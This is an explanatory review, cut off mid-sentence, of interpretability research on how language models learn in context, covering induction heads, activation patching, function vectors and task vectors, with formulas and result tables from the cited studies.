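# Function Vectors, Concept Induction Heads and Symbolic Heads: In-Context Learning Beyond Token Copying

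## In-context learning and token-level induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a capable model continues with "late". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model must infer the task from the two examples. Each example is called a "shot", so this is a two-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, a few-shot prompt contains a handful, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to thousands.

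In-context learning drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers have since tried to find which parts of a model produce it. The first mechanism they found was the induction head, which copies tokens that appeared earlier in the text. Later work found components that represent a task, a word's meaning or an abstract rule. Researchers still disagree about how much each of these mechanisms explains and whether that changes with model size.

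### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "The Dursleys" may take four tokens, ending with "leys". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

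Between the first step and the last, each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. A standard layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ as

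$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its output. Because every step is an addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components along the way. This is what lets researchers single out one component and ask what it contributed.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention module, move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position receives, and the weights sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, transforms the result, and adds it to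 the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it moves. Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized model with 7 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers. In the two-layer models, they found heads that continue repeated sequences, which they named induction heads. If the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, two heads working in sequence produce the natural continuation, C.

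1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends at every position to the token just before. It adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The position of C now holds a record that B came before it.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query from the current token, the second B. It forms its keys from the records that the previous-token head left. The key at C therefore matches the query, and the head attends to C. Its values raise the logit of whatever token it attends to, so C becomes more likely.

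An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because a head's attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions involved. Without an earlier head, the residual stream at C contains no information about which token preceded it. The rule works for any A, B and C. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. If the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

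Real induction heads are looser than this scheme. Anthropic's follow-up study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who replaced the attention of such heads with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by knocking out the previous-token head. The simple induction rule recovered only about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens added another 10%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more than exact matching, because a two-layer induction circuit can score every earlier stretch of text by how much it overlaps with the current one, allowing for gaps, and weight its prediction by those scores.

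To find induction heads in a large model, researchers use the prefix-matching score. They feed the model a random sequence of n tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measure how much attention each head gives to the token that induction would predict. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define it as

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1)$$

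Here α(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. Position i − n holds the earlier copy of the current token, and position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed it. A head that always puts all its attention on position i − n + 1 scores 1. Aoyama and colleagues normally use 50 random tokens repeated once, while Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens in four copies. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

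Prefix-matching scores form a continuum, so any cut-off for calling a head an induction head is a choice. The score covers only half of the definition that Olsson and colleagues use, which also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. A high score on random tokens does not show how much the head matters on ordinary text, and researchers have to intervene on the head to find out.

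### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching, a form of causal mediation analysis, replaces an internal activation with one from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching a component that handles only grammar will have no effect.

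Copying an activation from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the corrupted activation into the working prompt tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can identify different components. For example, if either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

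Ablation disables a component. The crudest version sets its output to zero, which can push the model far outside its normal operating range. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over many prompts. If the average covers a hundred sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in", the ablated head still supplies what they have in common, perhaps that a place name should follow, but not which landmark this is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserves what is constant. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes. Averaging over many different tasks removes a head's information about the task, while averaging within a single task would leave much of it in place.

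A small effect after ablating a head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant, because other heads sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers have used "in-context learning" for two different quantities, and a good deal of confusion has followed.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after seeing a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, for example, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give a model ten input–output pairs and one new input, then check its output. They do this with 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

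Token-loss difference measures in-context learning on ordinary text, without a task. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lower is better. Olsson and colleagues averaged the loss over many texts and compared the 50th token with the 500th. A larger drop between the two means the model gained more from the intervening text. They called this drop the "in-context learning score", and Yin and Steinhardt proposed the name "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy.

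The measures can disagree partly because they depend on predictions of different tokens. Late tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur. When Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after its induction heads formed, most of the changes were on repeated tokens, such as the "leys" in a later "Dursleys". Few-shot accuracy depends on the answer to one query, and that answer often does not appear in the prompt.

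The other reason is that token-loss difference compares a model with itself. A large model predicts better than a small one at both the 50th and the 500th token, and subtracting one loss from the other cancels the advantage common to both positions. Olsson and colleagues found a difference of roughly 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in nearly every model they tested, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better throughout, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens. A model can also do well on this measure by predicting early tokens badly. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a model that applies some of its layers twice and compared it with a standard 3-billion-parameter model. The looped model's loss fell more between early and late tokens,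 but it still predicted worse than the standard model at the end of the text.

Kapl and colleagues also found that, in all three models in their main comparison, disabling induction heads did more damage to token-loss difference, while disabling the heads that carry a task did more damage to few-shot performance.

### The 2022 argument for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers, meaning most of the token-loss difference. They examined 34 models throughout training and ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations.

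Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and very little token-loss difference. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a head's key could mix in the previous token, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, the jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer models.

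The ablations were even stronger evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. In small models with MLPs, the researchers considered the same result only suggestive of a primary role, because an MLP can depend on several heads at once, so the effects of removing each head separately don't sum to the effect of removing them together. They did not have a full set of ablations for the large models because running them would have taken too much compute.

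Olsson and colleagues graded their own case accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The rival explanation that worried them most was that the window might be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would appear then, but so might other mechanisms, and in a large model with many heads the others could account for more of the improvement. For the large models they had only about 15 snapshots of training, too few to distinguish such events.

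Later work has supported the timing result and made it more precise. In models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed points. Model size did not significantly improve the prediction. Small models form induction heads as early as large ones do, so the mere presence of these heads cannot explain why large models are better at learning from examples. The broader claim has less support. When Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy directly, they found that induction heads matter little for it in larger models.

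### What token copying cannot do

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models not only copy literally but also complete patterns by similarity, matching a token to a similar earlier one and predicting something similar to what followed it. One of their examples, from a 13-billion-parameter model, is a head that passed the test on random tokens and, given the same sentence in English, French and German, also attended to the earlier word whose translation was due next. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying (the scale runs from −1 to 1), and the researchers guessed that later layers did the remaining processing. Their hand-picked examples show that a head that copies tokens can also do other things, but they don't show how.

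The copying rule alone fails on simple prompts such as "chien → dog, chat → cat, cheval →". The correct answer, "horse", has not appeared in the prompt, so it cannot be copied. A pure token induction head would instead promote "dog" and "cat", because the current token is an arrow and those tokens followed the earlier arrows.

Abstract patterns pose a different difficulty, because the answer is in the prompt. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on sequences of the form ABA and ABB. In "ring tall ring, milk boat milk, lamp green", the next word should be "lamp". But "green" has not occurred before, so the induction head finds no match, and "lamp" has been followed only by "green". If the examples are instead "ring tall tall, milk boat boat", the next word after "lamp green" should be "green". To get both right, a model has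 to represent each word's position in the pattern, regardless of what the word is.

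## Function vectors: a task carried by a few attention heads

To continue "chien → dog, chat → cat, cheval →" with "horse", a model needs an internal state that represents French-to-English translation, whatever the words. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces such states to a small set of attention heads. A task's function vector (FV) is the sum of these heads' average outputs on prompts for that task. Adding the antonym FV while the model processes a prompt without examples often makes it answer with an antonym.

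Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the whole residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added this average to zero-shot prompts. When they added it at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. (Hendel and colleagues studied a similar whole-stream representation, the task vector, at about the same time.) This result shows that the residual stream holds usable information about the task, but the average also includes whatever else the prompts have in common. To isolate the task, Todd and colleagues looked at the attention heads, which bring in the information from the examples.

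### Extracting and adding the vector

The researchers ran the model on 100 ten-shot prompts for each task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Write $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the vector that head j in layer ℓ adds to the residual stream on prompt p, and $P_t$ for the set of prompts for task t. The average is

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts end in different queries, so this average reflects what the head does on antonym prompts in general, not the answer to any particular query.

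They then shuffled the labels in prompts for the same task, so that an antonym prompt might read "hot → short, tall → cold, early →". The words and format stay the same, but the examples no longer pair each input with its correct output, and the model becomes less likely to answer "late".

The next step is activation patching. While the model processes a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, the experimenter replaces one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measures how much probability the correct answer y regains. This is the causal indirect effect (CIE):

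$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to y. Todd and colleagues repeated this for every head on 25 shuffled prompts per task ($\tilde P_t$), then averaged over all tasks $\mathcal T$ that the model could do. In GPT-J there were 18 such tasks. Each head ends up with one score, its average indirect effect (AIE):

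$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal T|}\;\sum_{t \in \mathcal T}\;\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

The heads with the highest scores are the FV heads. If $\mathcal A$ is the set of them, the function vector for task t is

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at a single layer about a third of the way through the model. The heads are in several layers, but they all write to the same stream. Adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well.

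The researchers included ten of GPT-J's 448 heads in $\mathcal A$ because accuracy on most tasks stopped rising much beyond that number. For larger models they increased the number roughly in proportion, to 20 of 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. "A few heads" therefore means about 2% of a model's heads, and in the larger models that percentage is a result of this scaling.

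### A worked example

This example uses illustrative values for a toy model with three heads and a residual stream of two numbers. The correct answer is "late" on one shuffled antonym prompt and "down" on another.

| Intervention | P("late") | P("down") | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| Patch head A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Patch head B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Patch head C | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

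Patching A raises the two probabilities by 0.25 and 0.15, an average of 0.20. If antonyms were the only task, the last column would be the AIE, and A and B would be the heads to keep.

Suppose A's average output on intact antonym prompts is (2.0, 0.0) and B's is (0.5, 1.0). The function vector is their sum, (2.5, 1.0). In the zero-shot prompt "simple →", the residual stream at the chosen layer is (0.3, −0.4), and adding the function vector gives (2.8, 0.6). The later layers then process "simple" much as they would after a list of antonyms, and the probability of "complex" might rise from 0.02 to 0.60.

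Single heads in real models have much smaller effects. The highest AIE was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so the best head in each model restored only about four or five percentage points of probability. The function vector's effect comes from the sum of several heads' outputs rather than from any single head.

In GPT-J, the ten FV heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" and "short", as induction heads would. But only three of the ten have fairly high prefix-matching scores on random repeated tokens (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56), so most of them are not induction heads by that test.

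### Results on new prompts

Todd and colleagues reported their main results on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, countries to capitals, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten intact examples, so each percentage below is roughly the share of the model's few-shot ability that the vector recovered.

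| Model and layer | Shuffled labels | Shuffled + FV | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B), layer 9 of 28 | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), layer 15 of 44 | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, layer 26 of 80 | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The function vector, built from attention heads selected by their causal effect, gave GPT-J 57.5% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at layer 9 instead gave only 9.5%. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

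Zero-shot prompts are a harder test than prompts with shuffled labels because they contain only the query, so the vector has to supply all the information about the task. Prompts with shuffled labels still show the format and the kind of word to answer with, which is why the models get a third to a half of those queries right without the vector.

Results varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, the zero-shot score was 83.2% for capitals but 19.7% for the past tense. The vector had little effect on synonyms, sentiment classification, matching athletes to sports, or making a word's first letter lowercase, although GPT-J could do these tasks when given examples.

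The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences that didn't resemble a list of examples. With the antonym vector, for instance, GPT-J gave "finite" as the meaning of "limitless". The researchers added the vector at the end of the prompt and again at each generated token, then checked whether the correct answer appeared in the first five tokens generated. After a sentence such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Across five such sentences, accuracy with the vector ranged from 46.0% to 67.7%.

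Other vectors depended more on the wording of the prompt. The English–French vector scored 51.2% after "The word 'x', means" but 19.0% after "When I think of x, I usually". It also sometimes affected more than the translated word. When prompted for a synonym of "link", GPT-J with this vector gave "lien" and then continued the sentence in French, even though the vector came from single-word translations.

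These experiments show that the summed output of a few heads can be sufficient to start a task the model can already do, though this works better for some tasks than others. They don't establish whether the model relies on those heads, which may not be necessary when the prompt contains real examples.

### Instructions and output words

A function vector might work trivially, by making certain output words more likely. For example, a vector that only promotes the names of capitals would help on a task that asks for capitals, and the model might then use the query to pick the right one.

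Todd and colleagues applied the model's final conversion to token logits to each vector to see which words it promotes. The top tokens were often the kind of word the task called for. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector gave "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "negate", but the English–French vector gave nonsense.

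They then built substitute vectors that promote the same words to the same degree. One kind matched only the 100 most likely tokens, and the other matched all 50,000 or so. If promoting words were the whole mechanism, the substitutes should work as well as the originals. These are the zero-shot accuracies in GPT-J:

| Task | Function vector | Match on top 100 tokens | Match on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
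| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Countries to capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A list of likely answers explains much of the capitals vector but almost none of the antonym vector. The last column is harder to interpret because its substitute vector matches tens of thousands of scores. That many scores constrain a vector with a few thousand entries very tightly, so the substitute may be close to the original in other ways too.

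Two further arguments, from antonyms and from cycles, don't depend on this test. If the vector worked by shifting each word's representation to that of its opposite, adding it to "big" would give "small", and adding it again would give "big". Two equal shifts can return to the starting point only if the shift is zero. The same argument applies to cyclic sequences. With a "next item" vector, GPT-J output "Monday" for "Sunday" and "January" for "December", whereas without the vector it repeated the query.

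The second argument is that a function vector's effect depends on the layer where it is added. Function vectors worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect when added after about two thirds of the model's layers. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy dropped sharply after layer 48 of 80. A vector that promoted output words directly should work at any layer, because the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the end. The later layers must therefore process the vector, which they cannot do if it is added too late.

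*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) identifies some of the later components that Gemma 2 2B uses to complete patterns such as ABA. A function vector from 29 heads, multiplied by 25, raised zero-shot accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. The same vector achieved only 13% when nine retrieval heads were disabled. These late-layer heads turn a role in the pattern back into the token that fills it. A small group of heads can therefore supply the rule, but depends on later heads to carry it out.

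Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, examined the question of output words in newer models. The study covers 12 tasks in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, for 72 combinations. Each vector is the average residual stream at a given layer on few-shot prompts minus the average on zero-shot prompts, so it includes the output of every component up to that layer rather than only selected heads.

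Nadaf tested whether adding the vector, at the best layer and strength, produced the right answer, and whether the logit lens could recover that answer from the model's intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to tokens at an earlier layer. With a threshold of 10% for each test, both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations, only the vector succeeded in ten, and only the logit lens succeeded in three. For capitals in the Llama base model, the vector reached 88% accuracy with one prompt template, while the correct token was among the logit lens's top ten in at most 5.6% of cases.

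Stronger decoders reduced the gap but did not close it. A small neural network, trained to read the answer from the residual stream, succeeded in five of the ten cases. As a control, Nadaf trained a second copy on randomly reassigned answers, to detect whether a network had merely learned which answers are common. When the task was naming an object's color, the network seemed to succeed over 80% of the time, but the control did as well or better.

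These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, the main logit-lens readings come from zero-shot runs without the vector, and a model that isn't doing the task is unlikely to represent the answer. Nadaf also took readings with the vector added, which changed them a lot in Mistral but hardly at all in the Llama and Gemma cases where the lens had failed. Second, a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's actual next-token prediction, so if the model often gives the right capital but the lens still misses it, the capital probably comes a token or two later. This difference in scoring probably explains some of the gap.

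Nadaf found more direct evidence by converting the vectors to tokens. On average, no more than 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task, even for tasks with accuracy above 90%. Because the vectors come from the whole residual stream, this result does not show how many heads a task needs. It does support the view that the heads pass on something closer to an instruction than a set of answers, and that a vector's top tokens are a poor guide to whether it works.

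### Adding vectors to compose tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to build a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". From examples, they extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), giving the capital of the first item (Rome), and copying the last item (France). They then computed a vector for a fourth task, the capital of the last item (Paris):

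$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

Subtracting "first-copy" from "first-capital" should leave only the step from a country to its capital, and adding "last-copy" should apply that step to the last item. The table gives accuracies over all queries, including those the model gets wrong when given examples. "Extracted" is a vector taken directly from examples of the combined task, and "composed" is the vector this arithmetic produces.

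| Task on the last item | GPT-J: ten-shot / extracted / composed | Llama 2 70B: ten-shot / extracted / composed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Past tense | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 / 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Antonym | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
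| French translation | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |

In a few cases, the composed vector gave higher accuracy than ten real examples, nearly twice as high for capitals in GPT-J. It failed at translation in both models, although Llama 2 70B translated the last item correctly 84% of the time from examples. Composition did not improve steadily with model size. The composed capitals vector scored 0.37 in Llama 2 13B and 0.60 in the smaller GPT-J.

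Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the vector can separately trigger two processes, picking a word from the context and transforming it. The failures show that a sum of head outputs does not always separate this way. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) tests a related idea with trained vectors instead of vectors taken from the model's own heads. Adding the vectors for two tasks gave competitive results on the combined task, but training a new vector on ten examples of that task did better.

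### Which heads, and how few

The AIE picks out heads that make the right answer more likely on average, but it is little help in finding heads that make it less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for both kinds in three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains four examples, which are pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. In one family of tasks the rule is a comparison, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7, and in the other it is based on divisibility.

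Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depends on the example labels. Wang then changed the rule while keeping the query fixed, and measured whether each head moved the model towards the correct label (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). Across the six combinations of model and task family, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task family in which it had a role.

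The classification of heads as writers or cancellers held on 500 new prompts per combination. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and zeroing the writers' outputs lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect, so an experimenter who ablated only the whole group would have concluded that these heads do nothing.

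The accuracy gains should be treated with some caution. The models started at only 55% to 61% on a two-way choice, so they had barely learned the rules from the examples. When Wang used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, removing cancellers changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points, and removing writers actually raised accuracy on the divisibility rules. The log-probability gap shifted more consistently, and in the same direction under both methods.

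A head's role also depends on the task. When Wang tested the 410-million-parameter model's cancellers for the comparison rules on capitals, they also suppressed correct answers. On antonyms, however, they helped, and removing them lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. The AIE averages over tasks, so a head that helps with some and hinders others can get an unremarkable score.

Wang's results challenge the inference that if heads respond to a task, they carry it, because a third of the roles Wang assigned were suppressive. The results don't show that the FV heads of Todd and colleagues include cancellers. Wang chose heads by a different method, and Todd and colleagues' method of taking the highest positive AIEs would tend to leave cancellers out.

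Another way to find the heads is to ask which ones behave unusually. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, estimate from a large body of text how much attention each head normally gives to each type of token, and what it normally moves from there. Together these give the head's expected output $\hat a_{\ell j}$ at a given token, such as the colon in "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". The head's deviation on a task is the difference between its average output on the task's prompts and this expectation:

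$$r_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

Adler and colleagues rank heads by the length of this vector. The method needs no shuffled prompts and only one run of the model per prompt, whereas patching needs a separate run for every head. They compared the two rankings, taking ten heads from each, in GPT-J and Gemma 2 2B. They also compared two ways of building the vector, by summing the heads' average outputs or by summing their deviations. In GPT-J, the rankings shared four to seven heads, and the resulting vectors did equally well on all six tasks. In Gemma they shared only two or three, with these zero-shot accuracies:

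| Task | Patching heads: outputs / deviations | Deviation heads: outputs / deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Capitals | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.26 |

For antonyms and the past tense, two mostly different sets of ten heads each produced a working vector. So no single set of heads carries these tasks in Gemma, and the set an experimenter finds depends on the method. Relying on deviation alone can be misleading, as it was for capitals, where the heads behaved unusually but their outputs did almost nothing to produce the right capital.

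In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, the deviation vector conveyed only the kind of answer. With the capitals vector, the model output a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the idea that a few heads carry a task. It traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a new sentence after seeing examples with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Because the labels are invented, no model can know the task in advance. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty middle-layer heads record each example's class at its label. When the model reaches the query, about ninety later heads find the labels whose recorded class matches and copy them.

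No single head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so producing a typical preference of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. Amplifying a few of the ninety heads could not make up for the rest. Disabling six of the most prominent recording heads did no more damage than disabling six random heads from the same layers.

Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. Disabling them nearly tripled the model's average preference for the correct label, but it also left the model biased towards whichever label came last, so the suppression has a use. Wang's cancellers may have a similar use, though nobody has shown that they are the same kind of head.

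These results may differ from the original ones because the tasks differ. GPT-J learned antonyms and capitals in training, so a function vector only has to indicate which ability to use. An invented label has no meaning outside the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from the examples. There is good evidence that a few heads are enough for tasks the model has already learned, but the evidence from these models suggests that they are not enough for invented labels.

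## Task vectors in the hidden state and how examples combine into them

A function vector keeps only what a few chosen heads write at the last token. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the whole hidden state there instead, meaning the full residual-stream vector at one layer. They proposed that the early layers compress the examples into this vector, the task vector, and that the later layers apply it to the query. If T is the model, S the examples and x the query, the proposal is

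$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal A(S)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ stands for the early layers, which compute the task vector θ, and f for the later ones. Since every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, neither half of this is guaranteed. The vector must not depend on the query, and the later layers must not need the examples. (Researchers also use "task vector" for the difference between a model's fine-tuned and original weights, which is a different object.)

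### Moving the hidden state to another prompt

One procedure tests both requirements. Take the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →".

1. Replace the query "early" with a dummy such as "simple". Run the model and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. The word "early" is not in this prompt, so the saved vector cannot contain its antonym.
2. Run the model on "early →" alone. After layer L, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the saved vector and let the remaining layers finish. They have no examples to attend to, but they can still attend to "early" at its own position.

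Hendel and colleagues did this with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters (three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J) on 18 tasks with one-token answers. They chose L on separate data, and the best layer was an intermediate one in every model. The transplanted vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

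On some tasks, accuracy fell much more than average when the vector replaced the examples. GPT-J's accuracy at converting capital letters to lowercase fell from 100% to 46%, and Pythia 2.8B's accuracy on English–French translation fell from 60% to 28%. But GPT-J was better at naming the next letter of the alphabet with the vector (100%) than with the examples (86%).

In a second experiment, the researchers gave LLaMA examples of one task, left them in place, and overwrote the hidden state with the vector for another task. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on this hidden state even when the examples are available. The test somewhat favors this conclusion, though, because overwriting also erases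 whatever the model had already computed about the first task at that position.

Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state, whereas Todd and colleagues add a vector to it. This may explain why using the whole hidden state worked so much better for Hendel and colleagues than adding its average to zero-shot prompts did for Todd and colleagues. Later comparisons on shared tasks have not found either kind of vector consistently better. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that in Llama 3.1 8B, function vectors did better at translation (64% against 53%) and task vectors did better at converting to uppercase (88% against 51%). A task vector is easier to obtain because it needs no search for heads, but it doesn't show which components produced it.

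### How the examples add up

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how several examples become one vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this for function vectors, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and found that the examples' contributions add almost linearly.

They used the function vector of a single prompt, which is the summed output of the FV heads at its last token. To isolate example i, they masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

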